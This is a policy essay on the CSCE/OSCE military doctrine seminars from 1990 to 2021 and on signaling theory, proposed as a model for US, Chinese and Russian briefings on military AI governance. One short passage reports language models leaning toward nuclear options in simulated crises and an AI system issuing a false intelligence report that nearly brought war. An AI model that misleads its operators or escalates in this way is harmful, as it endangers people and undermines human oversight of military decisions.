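# Reciprocal Military Doctrine Briefings as a Model for Exchanging AI Policy Between Rivals

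## What a military doctrine briefing is

On 16 January 1990, senior officers from 35 states, including the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, met in Vienna to explain their military doctrines to one another. The meeting lasted until 5 February. All 35 states belonged to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), whose members included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, even neutral ones. The White House (1990) announced that the participants would discuss "national military policies, forces, and budgets". President George H. W. Bush had asked General Colin Powell, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, to speak first for the United States. Stars and Stripes (1990), the newspaper of the American forces, described the meeting as the first exchange of its kind.

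After explaining in Vienna what American forces were for, Powell watched some of them train in Germany. A rival government has both the explanation and the forces' behaviour as evidence, and has to decide how much weight to give the explanation.

### Doctrine, posture and confidence-building

Military doctrine is a state's official view of what its armed forces are for and how they will fight. An account published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, places doctrine between politics and the army. Governments set the objectives, and doctrine specifies when and why the forces will deploy in peacetime and fight in war, what means they will use and how they will be organised.

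Soviet usage was broader. In July 1987 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, defined his country's doctrine as covering, in order, the prevention of war, the building of the armed forces, the preparation of the whole country to repel an attack, and methods of fighting. The next spring Akhromeyev, the Chief of the Soviet General Staff, gave the Polish General Staff a full lecture on the subject, *The Current State of Soviet Military Doctrine* (1988). An American officer would probably have called much of Yazov's list national policy. Two delegations in Vienna could therefore mean different things by the same word, so participants at a second seminar in 1991 proposed a comparative list of terms.

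Posture is the size, equipment, location and readiness of a state's forces. Rivals can observe much of it through satellites and attachés, but they learn about doctrine mainly from what the state publishes and says. At the 1990 seminar, the participating states discussed doctrine "in relation to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces", according to the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), a politically binding set of measures that came out of the same negotiations later that year.

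A doctrine briefing is an official explanation of doctrine to another state's officers and officials. It is usually oral, and the listeners can ask questions. Friendly states brief each other too. According to the OSCE's *Seminar on Military Doctrine promotes transparency, openness*, a speaker at a later seminar explained that forces serving together in a multinational operation need to know how their partners work. (The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or OSCE, succeeded the CSCE in 1995.) Between rivals, the aim is reassurance, which means convincing the other side that one does not intend to attack or exploit it.

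Diplomats class military doctrine briefings as confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs), or simply confidence-building measures (CBMs). As a working definition, these are agreed steps of openness or restraint that reduce misreading between states without changing the size of their forces. Lachowski (2004) points out in *CSBMs in the New Europe* that the states that negotiated such measures during the Cold War never settled on a common definition. He cites a much-repeated formula, "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Nearly all the debate over doctrine briefings is about whether the evidence they provide is credible.

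### The problem a briefing addresses

A general staff that counts a dozen armoured divisions across a border can't easily tell from photographs whether they are there to defend or to invade. It could lose a war by wrongly assuming they are defensive, whereas wrongly assuming they are hostile would waste money. So it plans for the worst and asks for more tanks. The neighbour, which already feared an invasion, sees the new tanks and reasons the same way.

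Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack, and the two can keep escalating even if neither is lying or aggressive. In quiet years, the result is an arms race that both would rather avoid. A crisis is more dangerous, because a government that expects an attack within days may see an advantage in attacking first.

Cold War Europe fitted this description well. Lachowski notes that both blocs wanted to avoid an inadvertent major war, and that the mass of conventional and nuclear weapons in Central Europe called for some mutual reassurance while disarmament remained out of reach. More accurate weapons counts could provide only part of that reassurance, because a count of tanks doesn't show what they are for. In a briefing, the speaker gives a reason for the divisions at the border, and the listener can ask why, if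 the reason is defence, the divisions have the equipment they have.

All of this assumes that the problem is misreading. If a state does intend to attack, its rival is right to be afraid, and a reassuring briefing does harm. An article on AI in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence and strategy outlet, acknowledges that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but says they may still help in such a case because a departure from shared expectations can serve as early warning.

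### Briefings beside other measures

Doctrine briefings came late among confidence-building measures. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the CSCE's founding agreement, set modest rules on announcing large manoeuvres. By 1990 the CSCE states had much stricter rules, with the thresholds shown here.

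| Measure | What the rival learns | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whatever a leader chooses to send in a crisis | The price of a line and its operators |
| Annual data exchange | Locations of headquarters, authorised manpower and numbers of major weapons, down to brigade or regiment | Secrecy about where its units sit in peacetime |
| Prior notification | Purpose, dates, area and units of a land exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, at least 42 days ahead | The option of massing troops unannounced under cover of training |
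| Observation | What two observers from each state can see of a land exercise with 17,000 troops or more | Some privacy for its commanders and their methods |
| Inspection | What up to four inspectors find in 48 hours in an area of their choosing, having entered the country within 36 hours of asking | The right to refuse, up to three times a year |
| Doctrine briefing | The state's own account of what its forces are for | Officers' time, and some embarrassment if later conduct does not match |

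The briefing is the only measure listed that deals with long-term purpose, and it requires almost the least of states. It was also the least binding. Under the Vienna Document, a state had to give notice of its exercises and admit inspectors, and it could not delay an inspection by disputing the reasons for it. Doctrine seminars appeared only in the preamble, as something the states had held and would hold again. According to Lachowski, the 1999 edition only encouraged periodic seminars.

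The gap between talking and showing was narrower on paper than the table suggests, because the CSCE states included briefings in several of the stricter measures. Observers at an exercise received a map, an opening briefing on the exercise's purpose and phases, and then daily briefings. Inspectors could ask the local commander to brief them. Visitors to an air base were told the base's purpose and could then look at every type of aircraft on it. In each case, the listeners could compare what they were told with what they saw the same day. Listeners at a doctrine seminar have to make that comparison later, using their own countries' intelligence.

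This difference reflects a dispute from the 1950s. Lachowski writes that the Soviet Union then favoured a broad "political–declaratory" approach to confidence-building, while Western governments wanted a "military–technical" one. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, Moscow denounced the idea as legalised espionage. A doctrine briefing takes the form of a declaration, the kind of measure that the West had trusted least and that a secretive government finds easiest to accept.

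The more expensive measures also had failures. Lachowski judges the record of the Helsinki rules between 1975 and 1985 to be generally disappointing, because Warsaw Pact notifications were formally correct but gave the West little information. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, the same procedures were useful for intimidation, since announcing a manoeuvre near a neighbour's border can be a threat. The closest written equivalent to a briefing, the right to demand an explanation, within 48 hours, of any unusual military activity, did no better. States invoked it three times during the Yugoslav crisis of 1991–92, and Lachowski attributes its failure partly to the lack of a clear definition of "unusual". A politically binding promise also doesn't stop a state from leaving. Russia announced in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would stop supplying the data on its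 forces.

### The proposal for military AI

The same practice could extend to artificial intelligence. The United States, China and Russia would brief one another in person on how their armed forces govern AI, and take questions. Each state would explain its general principles for military AI, its human-control policy (which military decisions a person must make, approve or be able to stop) and its approval process (the reviews and sign-offs an AI system must pass before development, fielding or use). No state would hand over software, data or test results.

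States have good reasons to hold those back. A rival who obtained the software would gain the capability along with the reassurance, and might learn how to defeat it. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that experts consider machine-learning systems easier to attack than to design. A briefing also requires much less of great powers than a treaty would. According to War on the Rocks, they are unlikely to accept treaty limits soon because cheating would be hard to detect, states are reluctant to disclose what they have, and nobody knows yet how large the military advantage will be.

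Four military uses of AI matter most here. Target-recommendation software sorts through images and other sensor data and proposes what to strike. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself. Decision-support systems summarise a situation for commanders and may suggest courses of action. Early-warning systems look for signs of an incoming attack, including a nuclear one. Armies also use AI for supply and paperwork, but a mistake there is much less likely to alarm another country.

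Puscas gives examples of what can go wrong. A drone strays into a neighbour's airspace because its navigation fails, an air-defence system fires at an object that was never a threat, or an image classifier labels civilian buses as military vehicles. The danger of such an error depends heavily on timing. The stray drone might be a nuisance in an ordinary month but much more dangerous when the two countries are already close to fighting.

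The neighbour in that example has to guess whether anyone ordered the flight. A prior briefing could help it guess correctly, but could also mislead it. If a state has told its rivals that a person approves every strike, they have more reason to read an accidental strike as deliberate. A useful briefing would therefore have to specify at what point a person gives approval and what the machine may do without it, which governments may be uncomfortable disclosing.

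A second kind of misreading can happen without an accident. Two drones of the same model look identical from outside, even if one waits for an operator's consent and the other does not. A planner who cannot tell which kind a rival has will tend to assume that the rival has delegated more to machines than it admits, and may loosen the rules at home to keep up. This is the security dilemma again, but with less visible military posture to judge by. A briefing seems most useful in this case, provided the listeners believe it.

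A doctrine briefing helps much less when a system misinforms its own side. A War on the Rocks article notes that some language models have leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. It also says that in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, an AI system produced a false intelligence report that almost brought the United States and China to war. Knowing the other side's rules would not have corrected that report, though it might give an analyst reason to doubt an alarming one.

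Governments have shown interest in measures of this kind. American and Chinese leaders agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. In a later UNIDIR report, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas found that states with very different positions on autonomous weapons supported confidence-building, though some insisted that it must not replace a treaty. The states had hardly begun to discuss what the measures would contain.

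The value of military doctrine briefings was already in doubt in 1990, and Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, expressed both sides to Parliament. Hansard's *Military Doctrines Seminar* records him calling the Vienna seminar an "important and useful opportunity". He was more guarded in another answer, under Hansard's heading *Soviet Union*. He said senior Soviet officials claimed that their doctrine had been strictly defensive since 1987, but that people inside the Soviet Union were still arguing over its precise wording.

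In the favourable view, a briefing is a useful signal because it lets a rival's officers hear how the other side reasons and gives them a stated standard for judging its later conduct. In the sceptical view, it is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making the statement, which binds no one and cannot be checked at the time, so a state planning an attack would give the same briefing as a state that was not.

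## How the Vienna doctrine seminars worked and how they declined

The CSCE and the OSCE have held eight doctrine seminars, the first in 1990 and the most recent in 2021. If doctrine briefings can tell a rival something new, at least one of these seminars should have done so. The first brought the most senior officers of both superpowers to Vienna for three weeks. By 2021 the seminar had shrunk to two days over a video link, and the Russian defence ministry refused to send anyone.

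### Three weeks in 1990

In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact governments invited NATO to compare the two alliances' doctrines. The seminar that eventually took place included all 35 CSCE states, which held it as part of the negotiations on confidence-building measures they had begun in Vienna in March 1989. Powell and his Soviet counterpart, General Mikhail Moiseyev, attended it less than ten weeks after the Berlin Wall opened.

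The seminar's rules differed from those of the surrounding negotiations. Lachowski, who followed the talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes that participants had a mandate to build understanding through a free and open exchange, and not to propose substantially new measures. This probably made it easier for officers to talk. In a negotiation, if a general mentioned that his army trains for river crossings, the other side might demand that it give up its bridging equipment.

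The agenda tied doctrine to things that listeners could check. Delegations discussed how their forces were organised and deployed, what exercises they held and what they spent. If a delegation described its doctrine as purely defensive, listeners could ask why its army owned so many mobile bridges, why its exercises rehearsed attacks, or why its budget had not fallen. The three-week schedule also gave delegations time to consult their capitals before answering difficult questions.

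According to Lachowski, the Eastern delegations rejected strategies of counterattack and said they were moving towards a non-offensive defence. To outsiders, a plan to counterattack deep into an invader's territory looks much like a plan to invade. Given Cold War secrecy, it was striking that the delegations discussed this at all. But he also thinks the seminar came too early to reflect the upheaval in Eastern Europe, because some of the new governments had not had time to change their doctrines. They could only state their intentions. Western governments were still testing the Soviet claim to a defensive doctrine, and three weeks of discussion did not settle the question.

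Listeners may have learned most from disagreements within the Warsaw Pact, which no delegation had planned to disclose. Lachowski notes that these were already showing. NATO planners had to guess how many Polish or Hungarian divisions would fight alongside the Soviet army, so they had good reason to notice when officers from those countries stopped giving the same account as Moscow's. Unlike a single government's briefing, briefings by a whole alliance can reveal how far its members agree.

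The three-week seminar led the states to agree to exchange information on their military budgets and to meet every year to review how well they were carrying out agreed measures. Under rules the CSCE adopted that November, each state had to send the others its budget, broken down by a standard United Nations list, within two months of approving it. The others then had two months to ask questions, which the state promised to make every effort to answer "fully and promptly". The seminar also encouraged the states to plan a second one.

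### The second seminar, October 1991

The second seminar was planned for the spring of 1991 but did not open until 8 October. By then the United States and its allies had fought Iraq over Kuwait, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and a coup in Moscow had failed. Many delegations arrived with doctrines they were still rewriting. Lachowski says listeners looked for signs of where each country was heading, since few could expect definite answers.

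Over eleven days, the delegations agreed that offensive doctrines were no longer desirable or effective, that openness had become a normal part of military affairs, and that they all faced shrinking budgets and base closures. They were much less clear about what makes a military activity defensive, and without some answer to that, a defensive doctrine means little to a neighbour. Every delegation except the Soviet one recognised that NATO mattered to European security. This disagreement outlasted nearly everything else on the agenda, and NATO was still the main Russian complaint at the 2016 and 2021 seminars.

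The Soviet Union had also proposed a seminar on naval doctrine, but the United States did not accept, probably because the American navy was much stronger than the Soviet one. Washington would have had to explain the forces Moscow most wanted to hear about and would have learned less in return. Moscow had been in the same position in Vienna because its land forces were stronger.

The seminar no longer covered budgets, which had moved to the new annual review meetings. This was sensible, but it weakened the seminar a little because listeners could not ask about a doctrine and its cost in the same session.

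Participants suggested smaller meetings on single subjects, and two followed within months. Czechoslovakia sponsored one in Bratislava on converting arms factories to civilian production, and Poland and Hungary sponsored another in Vienna on armies in democratic societies. Lachowski saw a prevailing conservatism among the military at the main seminar, but he also thought the contact helped former adversaries get past old stereotypes. The Soviet Union dissolved about ten weeks after the seminar closed, so what its officers had said about future doctrine no longer applied.

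### What the Vienna Document requires

Over the 1990s the states began to explain their doctrine partly in writing instead of in person. Lachowski describes how the 1999 edition of the Vienna Document gave defence planning its own chapter, Chapter II, which the 2011 edition keeps. Every year each state sends the others a written statement of its defence policy, including its doctrine and any changes to it, along with its budget and its plans for the size, equipment and training of its forces. It must do so within three months of approving the budget. A state whose policy has not changed may refer to what it sent before.

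Any other state may ask for clarification, on much the same terms as in 1990. It has two months to send its questions, the recipient should make every effort to answer, and either may send the questions and answers to all the other states. Robert Mossinkoff, an OSCE official, pointed out this right when he explained the Document to legislators, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE parliamentarians consider the importance of military transparency and confidence building measures*. He said the returns show what states plan in the medium and long term.

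Compliance was poor at first but improved. Lachowski counts 22 states that sent no defence-planning information in 1994, 16 in 1997 and seven for 2002. Quality was harder to achieve. States complained that their annual discussions of the information were too brief and formal. One reform they proposed before 1999 was to make better use of requests for clarification, which suggests that they weren't making many.

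The Vienna Document still only encourages seminars. Paragraph 15.7 sets no date, agenda or rank for them, and it doesn't oblige anyone to attend or to answer a question. A state can skip a seminar without breaking any commitment, but it breaks a political commitment if it withholds its written statement. Anyone who wants to build on the Document for military AI, as Miotto proposes in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, would have to choose whether to copy the voluntary seminars or the politically binding written exchange.

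### From explaining doctrine to discussing threats

More than six years passed between the second seminar and the third. The later meetings attracted hundreds of people, but they were much shorter and their subjects changed.

| Seminar | Who came | Main subjects | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, 21 days | Senior officers from 35 states, including Powell and Moiseyev | Doctrine, posture, exercises, budgets | Annual exchange of budgets and yearly review meetings |
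| 1991, 11 days | Delegations of the CSCE states, including the Soviet Union in its last weeks | Doctrines in transition | Two specialised seminars in 1992 |
| 1998, 3 days | Over 350 military representatives from 54 states, with more than 30 chiefs of staff | Military reform, peacekeeping, regional conflict | Broad agreement on new risks |
| 2001, 3 days | Experts and senior officials | Local wars, terrorism, multinational forces | Suggestions that bound nobody |
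| 2006 | Over 300 officers, officials, academics and industry experts | Changes in doctrine and technology | The same themes again in 2011 |
| 2011, 2 days | Generals, officials and academics | Counter-insurgency, technology, work with civilians | Calls to update the Vienna Document |
| 2016, 2 days | Generals and officials, including an American and a Russian lieutenant general | Ukraine, exercises, NATO | Calls to review the five-year interval |
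| 2021, 2 days online | 300 to 350 people, with Russia represented only by its Vienna delegation | Deterrence, competition, cooperation, the pandemic | A proposal to make interim meetings regular |

The 1998 seminar drew the most senior participants of the series, and at it they stopped treating one another as the main threat. Lachowski reports that they agreed the threat of large-scale war had subsided, and one speaker called the period an "era of partnership". Armies now expected to manage crises abroad, so the discussion turned to terrorism, organised crime and the safety of troops on expeditions. In 2001 the participants again judged the risk of a general war to be low. The chairman suggested that states should also present their doctrines at ordinary meetings of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body for military matters. His conclusions were not binding, and the attacks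 of 11 September overtook them three months later. Participants had also proposed a fifth seminar for 2004, but the OSCE did not hold it until 2006.

By 2011 the seminar resembled a professional conference. The consolidated summary by the OSCE (2011) is largely about counter-insurgency and the lessons of Afghanistan and Iraq. Some of the discussion was candid. The American army's commander in Europe explained how battlefield experience had changed his service's doctrine, down to its use of YouTube videos and phone applications for training. One panellist told the Americans that their army had a blind spot, because it preferred to prepare for large conventional battles and resisted learning counter-insurgency. In the closing session, participants heard that four schools of thought were competing over American strategy, ranging from those who wanted to concentrate on insurgencies and failed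 states to those who worried mainly about conventional threats. Knowing about this debate helps a foreign planner see where doctrine may go next.

The seminar did much less for relations between Russia and the West. Russia had invaded Georgia in August 2008, less than three years earlier, and had issued a new military doctrine in 2010, but neither appears in the summary. The Russian panellist talked about globalisation and terrorism, and said his country would gladly help to update the Vienna Document on a more balanced basis. A German general was confident that nobody needed to prepare for a traditional war in Central Europe in the near future. He also recommended extending confidence-building measures to cover military doctrine, although this was already the sixth doctrine seminar.

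Ukraine told the same meeting that it had no desire to join any alliance, which was true of the government then in office. By the end of 2014 Ukraine had a new government, Russia had annexed Crimea, and the Ukrainian parliament had dropped the policy of non-alignment. Anyone still relying on the 2011 statement would have been wrong. With seminars five years apart, a briefing can easily go out of date before the next one.

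### The rivals face each other in 2016

By the mid-2010s the OSCE had a fairly exact procedure for a session. The two main speakers sent in their texts three weeks ahead so that delegations could prepare questions. At the session, a moderator introduced the subject, the main speakers had up to fifteen minutes each, and up to four panellists had five minutes each. Anyone could then speak for up to three minutes, and the organisers asked delegations not to read out general statements. A rapporteur wrote up the discussion afterwards, mostly without naming countries or speakers.

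These rules encouraged debate, but three minutes is very little time to explain a doctrine or question someone about it. If each of the 57 OSCE states had spoken once, they would have used nearly three of the roughly ten hours available. The agenda published by the OSCE (2016) lists planned speakers from only four countries (Sweden, Ukraine, Germany and Denmark) for the session on new and revised national doctrines. The United States and Russia spoke mainly in other sessions.

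The seminar opened on 16 February 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea. General Tom Middendorp, the Dutch chief of defence, said in his opening address that he had hesitated to come and wondered "why bother". He complained mainly about Russian exercises that began without warning, some of them with tens of thousands of troops. The Vienna Document has allowed for such exercises since 1990. A state must usually give 42 days' notice, but if its own troops have had no warning, it only has to tell the other states when the exercise starts.

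American and Russian generals then spoke on the same panel. They can be identified in the rapporteur's account from the agenda. Lieutenant General Ben Hodges, who commanded the American army in Europe, said that one participating state had invaded two others, in 2008 and 2014. He contrasted that state's sudden exercises with American ones, which he said his country announced months ahead. Lieutenant General Tretiyak, an adviser to the chief of the Russian General Staff, then said that Russian doctrine had not changed in recent years, but that military risks to Russia were turning into military threats. His examples were NATO's growing strength, its infrastructure near Russia's borders and a missile-defence system, evidently the American one.

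Tretiyak's first claim was true only if he meant the doctrine's basic principles, because Russia had published a revised doctrine in December 2014, fourteen months before he spoke. The seminar was a good opportunity to ask what the revisions were for, but nobody appears to have done so.

Delegations asked other questions, and the OSCE's account of the answers is the best evidence of how well the format could test a speaker:

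- The moderator asked whether Russia might return to the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Tretiyak said that this was possible in theory but not necessary.
- A delegation asked why Russia refused to work on updating the Vienna Document. He answered that the necessary conditions did not exist while NATO was approaching Russia's borders.
- Another wanted to know why peacekeepers who had finished their task long ago were still in place, apparently in Moldova. He suggested putting the question to diplomats.
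- Hodges faced a question about whether rotating American forces through Eastern Europe would break NATO's 1997 agreement with Russia. He said that American actions were fully consistent with it.

In a later session, someone asked Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms-control official, about her country's nuclear doctrine and about fast precision missiles. She reportedly replied that discussing new military technologies would be a good way to improve transparency.

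A well-informed listener would have learned little from any of these answers. The moderator, Judy Dempsey of the research centre Carnegie Europe, suggested that the speakers had presented "two competing narratives". One delegation objected that there was only one narrative, of a country violating the OSCE's principles. Another complained that people were discussing whom to blame instead of what to do. In the session on national doctrines, participants were reminded that observers would judge nations more by their deeds than their words.

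Some of those present still wanted to meet more often. The Austrian chief of staff questioned the five-year interval, and the chair and various participants called for a possible review of it. Austria then organised interim dialogues on doctrine in 2017 and 2019. Major General Hofbauer, who later described them for Austria, said that participants compared their assessments of threats, the strategic thinking behind their defence policies and the effect of modern weapons. One of the main findings was that tension between states had risen. When a moderator asked whether the dialogues had led to any further initiatives, Hofbauer suggested providing more information later in the year, according to the summary of the next seminar (OSCE, 2021). Several delegations, including Belarus's, wanted to make the dialogues permanent.

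### Russia stays away

In February 2021 the Russian defence ministry declined to attend the eighth seminar "due to unfriendly policies of the West", an explanation that *Russia Snubs European Security Panel in 30-Year First* (Moscow Times, 2021) attributes to Russia's arms-control delegation in Vienna. Russia still took part, but Moscow thought it inappropriate to send anyone more senior than the head of that delegation, Konstantin Gavrilov, according to *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar* (Liechtenstein, 2021). He told the participants that Russia was worried about NATO flights, ship visits and exercises near its borders, NATO battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic countries, and changes in American nuclear doctrine.

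Russian officials also complained that participants used the seminar for "monologues of an anti-Russian nature", and that it increasingly strayed beyond military doctrine into subjects such as cyber threats, disinformation and artificial intelligence. The second complaint would be awkward for anyone hoping to add military AI to this forum. Alexander Graef, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, told Liechtenstein that the refusal was a "carefully prepared political signal". He thought the meetings were valuable because Russian and NATO officers had few other chances to talk.

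The programme gave Moscow some grounds for its first complaint. The United States chaired the seminar and supplied the keynote speaker, General Tod Wolters, the American commander in Europe. Much of his address was about allies standing together and being "prepared to win" if deterrence failed, and he sounded like a commander addressing his own side. His colleague General Chris Cavoli came closer to giving a doctrine briefing. He explained that American forces hold large exercises in Europe because they would have to move to wherever a crisis broke out, and he explained why the army had merged its European and African headquarters.

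In their note for the session on deterrence, the organisers rightly asked states how they distinguish changes a neighbour needs to make to its forces for defence from aggressive ones. But the panel's two speakers came from the British and Lithuanian armed forces, and no session on the agenda had a Russian speaker. The chair's summary of the panel includes the finding that "deterrence is not threatening" and one participating state's concern about troops and exercises along its border. The panel could say little about whether deterrence looks threatening, because it had no speaker from the side that feels threatened.

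At the seminar, Ukraine presented its foreign intelligence service's assessment of the danger from Russia, as Apostrophe's *Kremlin raises the stakes* (2021) also reported. Its delegation said that aggression continued despite arms-control documents, confidence-building measures and peaceful doctrines, and asked how to change an aggressor's behaviour. Within two months Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. It launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, just over a year after the seminar.

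Less than two weeks before the invasion, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's other procedure for getting an explanation and formally asked Russia to account for its troops near the border. Ukraine said it received no answer within the 48 hours allowed. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the data exchange, a much bigger step than sending a junior delegation. The other states no longer received yearly figures on Russian units and equipment, so they lost one way to check what Russian briefers said.

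The OSCE says the seminar takes place every five years, so a ninth would have been due in 2026. By early October there was no public sign that it had taken place, though it could have been postponed or held without publicity.

### Why the seminars declined

One explanation is that doctrine briefings work only when relations are good, which fits the last decade well. Participants traded accusations at the 2016 seminar, the Russian generals stayed away from the next one, and the data exchange also broke down after the invasion of Ukraine.

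It fits the earlier years badly. The seminar shrank from 21 days to three between 1990 and 1998, when relations were about as good as they have ever been. Participants' rank also fell before the break. Powell attended in 1990, and a later holder of his post, General Henry Shelton, prepared remarks for 1998. In 2011 the main American military speaker was a lieutenant general, and the Russian one was a deputy to the country's most senior officer. More senior people may have attended without speaking, but the decline in rank seems clear.

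The rival explanation is that the seminars became routine once there was little new to explain. The chair of the 2011 meeting came close to saying this. According to the OSCE, he thought the difficulty of updating confidence-building measures could reflect a "sense of diminished urgency" now that the East–West conflict was over. He also defended the five-year interval, arguing that new military ideas take years, often decades, to become practice. By then, officers also had more places to meet. Lachowski points to the NATO programmes and councils of the 1990s that brought former adversaries together, and these must have taken over some of the first seminars' role.

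The states still had plenty to explain in 2011. Russia had recently fought a neighbour, rewritten its doctrine and begun to reform its armed forces. Officers spent the two days mainly on counter-insurgency, probably because most of them could agree on it. The seminar had become routine because it left out the subjects on which a briefing might have mattered.

The most plausible account combines the two explanations. In the good years, the states weren't afraid, so they didn't mind letting the seminar become short, general and polite. By the time they had something dangerous to discuss again, the seminar was a two-day conference with three-minute questions and no duty to answer.

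Still, a longer seminar probably would not have done much better in 2016. Tretiyak told the participants that agreement on military matters would have to wait until the West stopped containing Russia and reduced its military activity near Russian borders. In 1990 the Soviet government had wanted the West to believe in its change of doctrine, so it had a reason to answer questions. By 2016 Moscow no longer had that reason, and no change in procedure could have restored it.

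Poor relations had already made the discussions fairly useless, but states kept inspecting one another's forces for a time. Middendorp told the 2016 seminar that states were carrying out about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document. Dutch inspectors had visited south-western Russia, along the Ukrainian border, in 2015.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

There is very little direct evidence that a seminar changed any government's assessment of another. This counts only weakly against the seminars, because such evidence was unlikely to appear in the OSCE's summaries. They omit most names and record what people said, while the conclusions listeners drew went into classified papers at home.

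Most of the evidence comes from 1990 and 1991. When four British members of parliament asked what the first seminar meant for defence, Archie Hamilton described it, in a reply printed in Hansard, as a chance to exchange views, put forward British thinking and explore that of other nations. He did not mention anything Britain had learned or any plan it would change. Lachowski, who knew the talks well, is more favourable. He says the 1991 meeting helped to overcome stereotypes, but he gives no example of an assessment that changed. The budget exchange shows that the first seminar changed what states were willing to disclose. That is arguably a better result than a change of mood, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their estimate of the threat.

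The strongest case for the later seminars is Gavrilov's statement of February 2021. He objected to NATO forces in Poland and the Baltic countries, and that December Russia published draft treaties that would have required NATO to remove them. Anyone who heard him would have had a fair idea of what Russia would demand. But Russia had been making the same objections in public for years, and his listeners could not have learned from the statement whether it would go to war over them.

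## When statements between rivals carry information

Gavrilov would probably have made the same complaint in 2021 whether or not Russia meant to go to war over it. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem for more than fifty years, and have used models to work out fairly exactly when talk alone can inform a rival. In those models, it can do so in somewhat more cases than the sceptical view of doctrine briefings allows.

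### The cheap-talk charge

Suppose a general tells a rival's officers that in his army a person approves every strike an AI system proposes. He wants them to believe this whether or not it is true. If it is true, believing it gives them less reason to loosen their own rules. If it is false, believing it leaves them less prepared for a force that reacts faster than they expect. Making the claim has no downside for him, so he makes it in both cases, and listeners who understand his position learn nothing from it.

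In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out this logic for bargaining before a war. War harms both sides, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. But leaders who don't know how hard the other side would fight can't find out just by asking, because the other side has a reason to exaggerate. In Fearon's model, one state can seize part of what is in dispute, and the other then decides whether to go to war. Before the seizure, the defender can announce which interests it would fight for, with no penalty for bluffing. If the first state took less after a tough announcement, every defender, however weak, would make the toughest one available. The first state therefore takes the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the defender had said nothing.

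Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia would want to sound resolute whether or not it was. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning proved accurate, but the Germans could not tell it from a bluff.

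Russia wanted to seem tough in 1914, but a state giving a doctrine briefing usually wants to seem harmless. Fearon notes that states may also hide their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. He argues that the German chancellor did this in the same crisis by pretending to go along with British proposals for a conference.

Even an honest speaker may be unable to convince a rival. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were confident that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew much better than the Russians how good the Japanese army was, and they were willing to compromise. Had the Russians understood Japan's strength, they might have offered better terms. But Fearon points out that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and that Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.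 A briefer on military AI may have the same difficulty, because the details that would persuade a rival are often those that would help it fight.

### Costly signals and reassurance

The usual way for a state to make its statements credible is to send a costly signal. Expense alone doesn't reveal its intentions, because a parade costs a peaceful army as much as an aggressive one. According to Fearon, the signal must carry a cost that a less resolute state might be unwilling to bear. To reassure a rival, a state must instead make a gesture that it would not want to make if it were planning an attack.

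Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they spend money at the start, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer later if they break their word, typically through punishment by voters at home. Military moves often do both, as Slantchev argues about mobilisation. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two mechanisms that Fearon's pair leaves out.

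| | The state pays whatever it does next | What the state pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost comes now** | Sunk costs, such as building a base to protect an ally | Reducible costs, which the state can offset later by keeping its word |
| **Cost comes later** | Installment costs, such as running that base for decades | Tied hands, such as a public promise that voters will remember |

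A doctrine briefing falls mostly outside this table. It takes some officers' time, which an aggressor can spare as easily as any other government. A government that repeats the briefing publicly at home may tie its hands a little, though probably less if it controls the press.

Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). In his terms, signals, such as diplomatic notes, are statements or actions whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, and they carry no evidence of their own truth. Indices are things that observers believe are tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions and therefore hard to fake. A prepared briefing is a signal, while an army's fuel stocks are an index. Officers can also give away indices while briefing, as some Warsaw Pact delegations did in 1990 when their accounts differed from Moscow's. But once a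 state learns which indices its rival watches, it can start to manage them.

Andrew Kydd applied the idea of costly signals to reassurance. In his 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it in a paper discussed below, some states are greedy and want war while others only seek security, and a state's first decisions about arming can show which kind it is. In his later work, a reassuring gesture has to be large enough that a state planning to attack would not make it, but small enough that an honest state could survive if the other side exploited it. The standard example is the unilateral Soviet troop cuts announced in 1988.

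Scholars disagree about whether such gestures are usually available, a dispute Yoder and Haynes describe in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two harmless states end up competing. Their critics reply that a rational, harmless state should always be able to find a gesture that is costly enough to convince its rival without being too dangerous. A briefing cannot help either if the realists are right, because its listeners have to discount it. But if the critics are right, a briefing may be most useful for explaining a costly gesture's purpose.

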